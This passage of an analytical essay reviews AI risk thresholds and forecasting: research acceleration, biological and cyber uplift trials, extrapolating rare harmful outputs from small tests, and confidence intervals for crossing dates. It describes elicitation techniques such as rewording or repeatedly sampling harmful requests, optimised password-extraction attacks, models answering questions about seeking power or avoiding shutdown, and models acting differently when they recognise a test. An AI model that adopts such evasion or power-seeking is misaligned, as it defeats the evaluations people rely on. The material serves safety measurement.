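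The 15% is uncertain. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. Nobody has published how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

I think measuring the feedback directly is more promising than trying to settle σ from old company data, because companies could report the necessary figures every few months. But these measurements would show only whether acceleration has begun, not how long it will last. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% efficiency, so it can improve only by a factor of two. AI might speed up work on such code enormously and then have nothing left to improve.

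Tadepalli's simulation comes closest to ranking the unknowns. It has two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration. AI must take over human-only tasks quickly enough, and it must become efficient enough at automated tasks that the same computers can do more and more research. Each condition holds if its return is above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for the first (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the second (0.45 to 2.52).

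Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 random draws. Tadepalli warns that this share depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so it is not a probability of an explosion. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Learning σ would remove 2%, and learning the growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none.

It would be a mistake to conclude from this that Whitfill and Wu's question doesn't matter. Tadepalli's formula for the first return is

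k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R),

where s is the share of horizon growth that comes from better software, g_h is the growth rate of the horizon and g_R is that of research labour. With the central values, the result is about 1.4 at σ = 0 and 8 at σ = 0.83, the ends of the range Tadepalli used. It is above 1 either way, so σ hardly affects the outcome. But σ here mainly describes how well one research task can replace another, and the model leaves out computing power for experiments. It therefore can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration.

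### Biology has the least evidence

For biological weapons, the wording of a threshold can alone decide whether a model has crossed it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic wrote in that report that many models already give "significant help" if its threshold for novel weapons is read literally. It considered that reading a poor match for the risk it was worried about, and concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold.

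The most direct evidence comes from a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. The trial split 153 novices into a group with help from mid-2025 AI models and a group without. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded in one and five in the other. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial does not rule out a large drop in success or a doubling. To detect a doubling from 6.6% with 80% probability, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

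Results on the individual tasks are more informative. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The effect on a whole attack depends on how the steps combine. If an attack requires three difficult steps and AI multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4, the overall chance is multiplied by 2.7. Using the ends of the interval instead, the overall chance is multiplied by 0.4 or 18.

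Anterola and colleagues use the same kind of multiplication in their model of a biological attack, which has six stages from planning to avoiding detection. They consider acquisition, formulation and delivery the main bottlenecks because those stages depend on physical work and practical skill, but most tests cover knowledge and planning. Leading models score about 52% on a virology test where experts average 22%, yet the measured help they give with the whole process remains small and uncertain. Today's models would therefore be well past a threshold based on the virology score but might not have reached one based on the whole process.

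Multiplying the stages' probabilities can also understate the risk if the estimate for a stage counts only one of several ways through it. An attacker who tries two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 19% chance of getting through the stage.

Anthropic has run its own trials, using a doubling of participants' scores as a warning level. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, but Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. Anterola and colleagues note that these figures come from small samples and have no confidence intervals, so the rise toward 2 and the later drop may both be noise.

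Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a defensible common threshold for biology. Nobody has observed the number of serious attempts, their chance of success or the resulting deaths, so experts can refine their estimates but have no outcomes to check them against. They propose a rule for later use that would apply stronger safeguards if the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in attackers' success exceeded a level set in advance, such as twofold, and most of the help came at the bottleneck stages.

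Such a rule can take effect because the evidence is imprecise. Hong and colleagues' central estimate for a typical task is 1.4, but if the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its 90th percentile is about 2.1, slightly above the limit. In a larger trial with the same central estimate, the 90th percentile would fall below the limit. This seems to me a reasonable way to treat uncertainty about a catastrophic risk, and it would give companies a reason to pay for larger trials.

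### Could all companies use the same thresholds?

Each company sets its own danger thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the published cybersecurity thresholds and finds them weakly connected to evidence. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge. One of Magic's criteria is a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert to find new software flaws. Meta's threshold includes flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. A model could meet one of these criteria but not the others.

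Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for cybersecurity based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole attack at all within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). No model from before 2026 had done so. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

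This is clear and easy to check, but the result still depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't decide the result, but a single success is always enough to meet that requirement. The result also depends on the token budget, since the success rate kept rising with larger budgets and showed no sign of levelling off.

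Anterola and colleagues also estimated the harm that public access to such models would cause, by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage per success. Their estimate for Mythos Preview is $67.9 billion a year. For a model that never completes the simulated attack, the estimate is still $49.9 billion, about 50 times their $1 billion reference level. The harm estimate therefore doesn't support putting the threshold at the first completed attack. They say their proposal doesn't depend on the dollar figures, and base it on the change from no completed attacks to some.

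Many of the inputs are still *priors*, here meaning values that the researchers chose themselves:

| Input | Current basis | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide damage from cybercrime | Outside estimate of $500 billion a year (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion) | Every dollar figure |
| How that damage divides among types of attack | Prior, chosen so that the parts add up to $500 billion | Which attackers matter most |
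| How much restricted access reduces misuse | Prior, without measurements | Whether a restricted release is acceptable |
| AI's help to state-level attackers | Prior, set close to zero | Very little of the total |
| AI's help at the hard stages of a biological attack | No suitable estimate yet | Whether a biology threshold is possible |

The prior on restricted access matters most for a release decision. For Mythos Preview, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to reduce expected harm to $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting users would achieve this, but they present the figure as a target for auditors to check, not as a finding.

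Anterola and colleagues' proposal for AI research needs fewer assumptions about harm. A company would cross the threshold if its models improved at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. They chose these numbers to reconcile existing policies. Anthropic's threshold is double the past pace for a year, which produces one extra year's worth of progress. OpenAI's is five times the past pace, which produces the same extra progress in three months (4 × 3/12 = 1). But the period in OpenAI's policy is "several months", and if that means six, its threshold requires twice as much extra progress as Anthropic's.

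Opus 4.5 scored 145 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and 134 days later Mythos Preview scored 161. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, well short of the proposed fivefold threshold. Yet Mythos Preview was already about 10 points above the earlier trend. At the same pace, Anthropic's models would be a full year ahead of that trend after about seven months, without ever crossing the threshold. A limit on the extra progress a company accumulates within a year would catch both a short burst and a slower but sustained acceleration.

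## Can rare dangerous outputs at deployment scale be forecast from small tests?

Scale can also make a threshold impossible to test. Developers test a finished model on a few thousand queries, and its users then send billions. A failure that occurs once in ten million queries is too rare to show up in the tests but would happen about 100 times in every billion queries.

### What zero failures can show

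Suppose each query has the same probability p of producing a dangerous output, independently of the others. The chance of no dangerous outputs in n queries is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a test of n queries produces no dangerous outputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n.

If 3,000 test queries produce no dangerous outputs, the upper bound on their rate is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a billion queries would still produce a million dangerous outputs. Lowering the bound to 1 in a billion would take three billion test queries with no dangerous outputs.

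The bound also assumes that the test queries are a random sample of what users will send. Suppose 1% of users' queries are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model answers 5% of those dangerously. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 2,000, but the testers may see no failures. If they run 30,000 more queries of the kinds they already had and still see none, the bound drops below 1 in 10,000, which is less than the true rate.

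Asking each question only once also hides failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Many requests that the model seemed to refuse reliably therefore had a small but measurable chance of getting a harmful answer.

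### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use those small chances to forecast failures that the test itself is too small to contain. They start with each query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A higher score means a riskier query.

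Next they look at the share of queries S(ψ) that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* type, for which the logarithm of S is nearly a straight line at high scores:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative.

They estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is where S equals 1/n, so

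ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a, and pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

(The paper prints the first formula with the wrong sign before b.)

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The scores are −2.63 and −2.22, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. On this line, the exponent of the worst query's probability shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, from −6 at 100 queries to −4 at 1,000, −2.67 at 10,000 and −1.78 at 100,000. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore about 1.7%, compared with 0.01% for the worst query in the test.

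Extrapolating along the line magnifies small errors in the test. If the 10^−4 was off by a factor of three, the forecast becomes 0.3% if it was too high, or 6% if it was too low.

Even if the line is exactly right, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of n queries exceeds the forecast pₙ, so pₙ isn't a cautious upper limit either. To reduce that chance to 5%, a developer would need to read the line at about 20n instead of n.

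Besides the worst query, many queries that are each low-risk can add up to a large risk. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, along with the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested four Claude models and mostly measured the probability that a model would output one fixed harmful sentence or a key word in it, because this takes a single calculation per query. They made forecasts from small random subsets of the queries and compared these with results on much larger sets.

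For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which amounts to extrapolating from typical queries instead of the riskiest ones. When they sampled full answers, too many probabilities were zero to fit the curve, so they used the highest probability seen in the test as the comparison instead.

| What they forecast | Test queries | Queries forecast | Typical error, tail method | Typical error, comparison |
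|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst query, fixed harmful sentence | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability, key word | 100 to 1,000 | Up to 100,000 | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, fixed sentence | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |
| Worst query, full sampled answers | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 3 |
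| Worst system prompt, misaligned choices | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | Factor of 1.1 | Factor of 1.3 |

The last row comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. It answered them under 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer to a model).

The average error was a factor of 47, but many of the probabilities were so small that even a hundredfold error, such as 10^−28 instead of 10^−30, has no practical consequences. The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least about 2,500 on average. With 1,000 test queries instead of 100, the typical error fell from a factor of about 100 to about 20.

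The fourth row is closest to what a developer wants to know, because it counts any answer that contains the key word. When no test query had reached a 50% elicitation probability but a later query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. The task was also easiest in this row, since the larger sets had at most 10,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues claim success over ranges of up to three orders of magnitude. Their experiments don't support forecasts for billions of queries, because none of the larger sets came near that size. They think the method could "seamlessly extrapolate" that far because it is only slightly farther on their logarithmic plot.

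### Where the line bends or breaks

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran the most direct later test of the method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, only an eightfold increase, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

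Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three sources:

- Chance affects which queries end up in the test. With ten points and the usual way of placing them on the plot, this tends to push the forecast too high. It fits with Jones and colleagues' finding that their worst-query forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.
- The tail may curve. If it is heavier than the Gumbel type, the forecast is too low, and if it is lighter, the forecast is too high.
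- A rare, riskier kind of query may be missing from the test. The line then describes only the common kinds, and the forecast can be far too low.

They built an example of the last problem in which a model must keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the 44 prompts include no such attack, no method of fitting their scores could reveal one.

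Curvature is also hard to detect because estimating the shape of a tail takes many prompts. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied toxicity scores of four open-weight models, using an index that is zero for a Gumbel-type tail and positive for a heavier one. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97, and a standard goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that even a difference of 0.1 takes about 31,000 prompts to detect reliably, so ten points from a test of 1,000 can't show whether the tail is straight.

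Zhou's results also give the Gumbel assumption some support. On a logarithmic scale, the index was close to zero for most of the models. The tails looked very heavy when measured as plain probabilities, but this was because the scores piled up near their maximum of 1. Zhou scored the toxicity of single answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about elicitation probabilities.

### Extensions from 2026

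Full sampled answers are the most useful to measure, but they also take the most compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by altering the model's internal activations to make it give harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators usually can't use it on a closed model.

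They also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to break the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A test set with one wording per question can therefore miss most of the risk.

Angell and colleagues report that their estimates accurately predict the worst case on unseen queries, but their test was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues used. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the other 70%, which is only about 2.3 times as many. They also split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same question would usually have ended up in both sets.

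Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and about 3 on the toxic prompts. Without a safeguard in the training, the forecast also improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. A developer who uses this method therefore has to report the level of risk as well as the forecast error.

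The best method also depends on which errors matter more. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared ways of estimating probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 in very small models. Methods that search for a triggering input often found none and returned an estimate of zero. When underestimates counted much more heavily than overestimates, a method that tends to overestimate could score better than a less biased one. Overestimating is probably acceptable for catastrophic risks, as long as the developer says that the estimate is likely to be too high.

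### Assumptions a developer has to state

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) stresses that a failure probability has no meaning without a stated set of queries. Searching for the worst prompt can show that a failure exists, but not how often users will run into it. A developer who publishes a forecast should therefore say where the test queries came from and why real ones should resemble them. When Schwarzer and Niekum built their tests only from the mildest type of password attack and forecast the results of the other types, the squared error more than quadrupled.

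The forecast also assumes that nobody adapts to the model. Jones and colleagues drew every query independently from the same prompt, but real attackers learn from refusals and can share what works. Someone who finds a single query with a 0.1% chance of success and sends it 5,000 times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models such repeated attempts by treating success probabilities as following a statistical distribution, but it does not account for attackers inventing new types of attack.

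The third assumption is that the tail stays regular up to deployment scale. A developer can make this assumption easier to judge by publishing the plot of the highest scores, the number of points in the fit and the forecasts from other reasonable choices. Jones and colleagues gave their forecasts without uncertainty ranges, which they list as future work.

### What held-out queries can check

A developer with 100,000 scored queries can make a forecast from 1,000 of them, check it against the other 99,000, and repeat this with many different subsets. Jones and colleagues did this with up to 1,000 random test sets per topic. The comparisons show how often the forecasts are too low and by how much. METR's six-month projection lacks this kind of track record.

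The check works only up to the size of the larger set. If one query in a million is especially dangerous, a set of 90,000 queries has a 9% chance of containing one, while a billion would contain about 1,000. Held-out queries also come from the same source as the test, so the check can't detect whether real users behave differently, or whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Records of real use can partly address these problems. A developer could forecast the next hundred million queries from the first million and tighten the safeguards if the forecast turns out too low.

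Forecasters have very little held-out data for testing predictions of a future model's abilities. They can set aside the newest models and try to predict their abilities from older ones, but there are only a few dozen leading models, all from a single history. Forecasters can repeatedly draw queries to an existing model from the same source, but they can't sample the next model before it is built, and it may come from a new training method.

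## How wide should the stated range be?

Forecasters have no earlier crossings to check against, so they have to build the range for a crossing date from separate sources of uncertainty and decide which to include.

### What a range can include

Suppose the best model's horizon is 3.38 doublings below the threshold and grows by 2.79 doublings a year. The crossing is then 3.38 / 2.79 = 1.21 years away. These inputs are illustrative but close to METR's figures for a starting horizon of 16 hours, a threshold of one working month and a doubling time of 131 days.

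*Sampling error* is uncertainty in the measured gap that arises because a task suite includes only some of the possible tasks. *Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about fitted quantities such as the growth rate. A range can also allow for the choice of model, the position of the threshold and future breaks in the trend. In the table, only one of these changes at a time.

| What varies | Example | Crossing |
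|---|---|---|
| Today's measurement | Gap of 2.03 to 4.73 doublings | 0.73 to 1.70 years |
| Growth rate | 2.22 to 3.36 doublings a year | 1.01 to 1.52 years |
| Choice of model | Each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before | 1.07 to 1.37 years |
| Position of the threshold | 40 hours or 2,000 hours | 0.47 to 2.50 years |
| Trend break | Growth rate doubles or halves after six months | 0.86 to 1.92 years |

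A bootstrap interval covers only the first two rows, and those only partly, because errors in the human times carry over into every random draw. It leaves out the other three rows because every draw uses the same type of curve and the same threshold and assumes that the fitted rate will continue.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample is. He thinks identification problems are often the bigger difficulty. More tasks and more models would reduce the uncertainty in the first two rows of the table but do little to reduce it in the other three.

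### The crossing date as a ratio

Even the part that bootstrapping covers needs care, because the crossing date is a ratio, the gap divided by the growth rate. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, points out that the same ratio appears whenever someone fits a straight line and calculates where it reaches a given height. The estimated date becomes unreliable when the growth rate is uncertain and could be close to zero.

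The classic solution is *Fieller's interval*. Let g be the estimated gap and r the estimated rate, with standard errors s_g and s_r. If the true crossing time is T, the true gap minus T times the true rate is exactly zero. The estimated version, g − T·r, therefore scatters around zero. If the two errors are normally distributed and independent, its standard deviation is √(s_g² + T²·s_r²), and in 95% of repetitions

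(g − T·r)² ≤ z² · (s_g² + T²·s_r²), with z = 1.96.

Fieller's interval consists of all the values of T that satisfy this condition. Multiplying out gives a quadratic inequality:

(r² − z²·s_r²)·T² − 2·g·r·T + (g² − z²·s_g²) ≤ 0.

With standard errors of 0.69 for the gap and 0.29 for the rate, this becomes 7.46·T² − 18.86·T + 9.60 ≤ 0, which holds for T between 0.71 and 1.82 years. The interval extends further above the estimate of 1.21 years than below it, because a growth rate below the estimated rate delays the crossing by more than a rate equally far above it brings the crossing forward.

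A common shortcut, the Taylor or delta method, treats the ratio as approximately linear and gives 0.67 to 1.76 years. The difference hardly matters here. Franz considers the shortcut safe for 95% limits when the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its value, and here it is about a tenth.

Two of the assumptions probably make the interval too narrow. The errors in the gap and the rate are related, which METR's projection allowed for. A correlation of −0.5 would widen the interval to 0.65 to 1.98 years. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview is also lopsided, with an upper end of 55 hours. If the true horizon were 55 hours, the gap would be 1.6 doublings and the crossing about seven months away.

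### When the range has no upper end

Now suppose the growth rate is much less certain, with a standard error of 1.5 instead of 0.29. A forecaster could have this much uncertainty if they believe the trend has recently changed and use only the models released since. Five models spread evenly over six months, each typically off the trend by a factor of 1.5, would give a standard error of about 1.5.

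The 95% range for the rate now runs from −0.15 to 5.73 doublings a year, so it includes zero. The first term of the inequality becomes negative:

−0.86·T² − 18.86·T + 9.60 ≤ 0.

This holds for every T above 0.50 years and for every T below −22.4 years, which corresponds to a falling trend that passed the threshold long ago. For someone planning ahead, the crossing is at least six months away and might never happen.

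| Standard error of the rate | Fieller's interval | Taylor method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.71 to 1.82 years | 0.67 to 1.76 years |
| 1.0 | 0.58 to 4.2 years | 0.23 to 2.19 years |
| 1.4 | 0.51 to 74 years | −0.07 to 2.50 years |
| 1.5 | 0.50 years or more, without limit | −0.15 to 2.58 years |

The shortcut still gives an upper end of 2.6 years in the last row, although the data are compatible with no growth. Franz found a similar gap in a published experiment. For one of the experiment's ratios, Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while every other method gave less than 10.

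von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, show why this happens with a picture. Put the rate on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis, and draw an ellipse around the estimated point to represent the uncertainty. The slope of a line from the origin to the point is the estimated crossing time, and Fieller's interval contains the slopes of all the lines from the origin that meet the ellipse. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where the rate is zero, these lines include a vertical one and the slopes have no limit. If it contains the origin itself, every slope is possible and the data rule out nothing. That would be the situation of a forecaster who knew neither how fast models were improving nor whether the best one had already reached the threshold.

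No method can always give a finite range here and also keep its promised coverage. *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter in Errors-in-Variables* (Gleser and Hwang, 1987) proves that for some problems, including this kind of reading backwards from a fitted line, no confidence interval can have both a finite average length and any guaranteed coverage above zero. *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models* (Dufour, 1997) extends the result to a much wider class of weakly identified quantities.

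Suppose progress has almost stopped and the true rate is one doubling in 1,000 years. A few years of data would look the same if the rate were one doubling in a million years, or zero. A method that always gives a finite range will produce much the same upper ends in all three cases. Some possible true crossing time will therefore lie beyond nearly all of those upper ends, and the method's coverage for that time will be close to zero. A method can avoid this only by giving a range without an upper end when the data can't rule out a rate of zero.

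Dufour shows that if the true rate is zero, a valid 95% method must give an unbounded set at least 95% of the time. At other rates the probability is smaller but never exactly zero. With a true rate of 2.79 and a standard error of 0.29, the probability is negligible, because the estimated rate would have to be more than seven standard errors too low. With the same true rate and a standard error of 1.5, Fieller's set is unbounded about 54% of the time.

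"Guaranteed coverage" here means coverage in the worst case. Franz's simulations confirm that methods that always give finite ranges can still work well when the rate is clearly above zero. But a larger sample doesn't restore the guarantee. According to *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions for errors-in-variables models* (Hwang and Liu, 1992), the minimum coverage of finite ranges in such models is zero at any fixed sample size. Dufour adds that bootstrapping can't solve the problem as long as it produces finite ranges. Franz describes a version that can solve it, in which the forecaster bootstraps the standardised difference between g and T·r instead of the ratio.

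Assuming only that the rate is above zero doesn't set a latest crossing date either, since the rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. If the forecaster assumes at least half a doubling a year, a gap of 3.38 doublings closes within 6.8 years, but that limit comes from the assumption, not the data. For an S-curve with an unknown ceiling, any finite latest date also depends on what the forecaster assumes about the ceiling.

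Franz warns that if forecasters publish a date only when its range is finite, the coverage of the published ranges can be arbitrarily low, because Fieller's 95% includes cases where an unbounded set contains the true date. A better option is to invert the ratio and report the share of the gap that closes each year, which is between −4% and 201% in the second example. This range is finite and contains the same information, and readers can immediately see that the data are compatible with no progress.

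### Three ways to combine models

Fieller's interval still assumes a single straight trend. Some forecasters use only the simplest curve that fits. Manski objects that he knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He counts "wishful extrapolation", or extrapolating on untenable assumptions, among the practices that lead researchers to claim more certainty than they have.

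A *weighted average* keeps all the models. The chance of a crossing by a given date is

P(date) = w₁·P₁(date) + w₂·P₂(date) + …,

where P₁ is the chance according to the first model and w₁ is the weight on that model. This gives planners a single set of probabilities, which they can use to compare costs and later check against events. The difficulty is choosing the weights. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. In Moss's fits, the quadratic curve had roughly an even chance of reaching a 125-year horizon before 2030, and the linear trend almost none. The combined chance is about 25% if the two curves have equal weight, and about 5% if the quadratic gets a tenth.

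An average date can also be misleading. With equal weights on those two curves, the average falls in spring 2031, before the linear trend's 95% interval begins and more than a year after the quadratic curve's average. That date is a poor single forecast under either curve, so the forecaster should publish the whole distribution.

An *envelope* runs from the earliest start to the latest end of all the models' ranges. For a one-month horizon, Moss's three curves without a ceiling give an envelope from March 2027 to May 2029. This method doesn't require weighting the models, and if one of them is right and its range has 95% coverage, the envelope has at least 95% coverage. But adding a model can never narrow the envelope, and one bad model can set both ends. Including Moss's saturating curve, for example, leaves the envelope with no latest date. The envelope also doesn't show how much the models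 agree, because nine similar ranges and one outlier can produce the same envelope as ten ranges that are all different.

The third approach, which Manski has developed since 1990, starts from assumptions instead of a list of models. The forecaster finds every answer compatible with both the data and the assumptions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines a quantity as *partially identified* if the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it.

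The simplest bounds use only the fact that an outcome has a minimum and a maximum. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) applies this to cases with no data by filling in the lowest possible outcome for one bound and the highest for the other. Suppose 60% of a job consists of tasks of lengths that a test suite covers, and a model passes 70% of these. The other 40% are longer than any task in the suite. The model's success rate on the whole job is then between 42%, if it fails all the long tasks, and 82%, if it passes them all. More tests on short tasks can't narrow this range. But if the forecaster assumes that the model does no better on long tasks than on short ones, the upper bound falls to 70%.

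For a crossing date, the important assumption concerns future growth. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, contrast assumptions that something stays exactly the same with *bounded variation*, which allows it to change by a limited amount. They use this for comparing public policies, but it carries over easily. Suppose the average growth rate up to the crossing differs from the past rate by no more than a factor of k. Then

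g / (k·r) ≤ T ≤ k·g / r.

| Largest change in the growth rate | Gap of exactly 3.38 doublings | Gap anywhere from 2.03 to 4.73 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 years | 0.73 to 1.70 years |
| Factor of 1.5 | 0.81 to 1.82 years | 0.48 to 2.54 years |
| Factor of 2 | 0.61 to 2.42 years | 0.36 to 3.39 years |
| Factor of 3 | 0.40 to 3.63 years | 0.24 to 5.09 years |

A reader who thinks a factor of two is too large can use the row above. People who would never agree on the weights for four curves may agree more easily on a limit like this, and Manski argues that conclusions from weak assumptions can win wide agreement. But choosing k still takes judgement, and the bounds don't show which dates inside them are more likely.

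### Do very wide ranges inform anyone?

The most common complaint about worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to use. *A First Course in Causal Inference* recounts that in 1953 the statistician William Cochran tried them for surveys with missing answers and gave them up because they were often very conservative. It adds that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect are often of little practical interest because they often include zero, but that the idea becomes powerful when combined with other assumptions.

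Dominitz and Manski accept that a range can be too wide as well as too narrow. A planner who considers too few possibilities will judge some good options clearly inferior to others, while one who considers too many will keep options that should have been ruled out. Dominitz and Manski want to avoid both "incredible certitude" and "nihilism", but concede that this advice is too loose to apply as it stands.

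Their new proposal is to give each possibility a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, instead of treating it as either possible or impossible. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to one, so a forecaster can add a new curve without lowering the others. The forecaster can also include a leftover possibility that nobody has described. A forecast could then give a narrow range for steady growth inside a wider one for less credible changes. The weakness is that no outcome can show whether a membership of 0.4 should have been 0.6. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, makes the related suggestion of stating the evidence for and against an event separately, so that the remainder shows how much is unknown.

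Whether a range is too wide depends on what someone needs to decide. The factor-of-two row runs from about four months to 3.4 years. That range is too wide for choosing a launch date, but a company that needs six months to build its safeguards can see from it that waiting to start is risky.

In the illustrative case, 0.5 to 2.5 years is a better main range than 0.7 to 1.8. The wider range allows for growth speeding up or slowing down by a factor of 1.5, which is about how far METR's fastest and slowest doubling times are from its middle one. The narrower range is still worth publishing as the forecast if growth stays steady. The wider range should not be labeled 95%, because we can't tell from the record how likely the change is to stay within that factor. Both ranges assume the same threshold position, so a different position needs its own forecast.

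### Scoring a range

Once outcomes are known, the obvious check is coverage, the share of stated ranges that contained the outcome. But a forecaster can reach 95% coverage without telling people anything useful, by stating "0 to 1,000 years" 19 times and an absurd range that is sure to miss once.

The *interval score* penalises both width and misses. For a range from l to u with a target coverage of 1 − α, and an outcome x, it is

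(u − l) + (2/α)·(l − x) if x is below l,
(u − l) if x is inside the range,
(u − l) + (2/α)·(x − u) if x is above u.

Lower scores are better. At 95%, α is 0.05, so each year by which a range misses adds as much to the score as 40 years of extra width. If the crossing comes after 1.5 years, a range from 0.71 to 1.82 scores 1.11 and a range from 0.5 to 3 scores 2.5. If it comes after two years, the narrow range scores 8.3 and the wide one still scores 2.5. Over many forecasts, the wide range does better if the narrow one misses by more than about 13 days on average, counting each hit as a miss of zero. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of their actual beliefs, so they gain nothing by overstating or understating their uncertainty.

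An unbounded range has an infinite score, even when it is the only honest answer. A scorer can avoid this by fixing a final date in advance and treating every later crossing as if it happened on that date, or by scoring forecasts of the share of the gap that closes each year.

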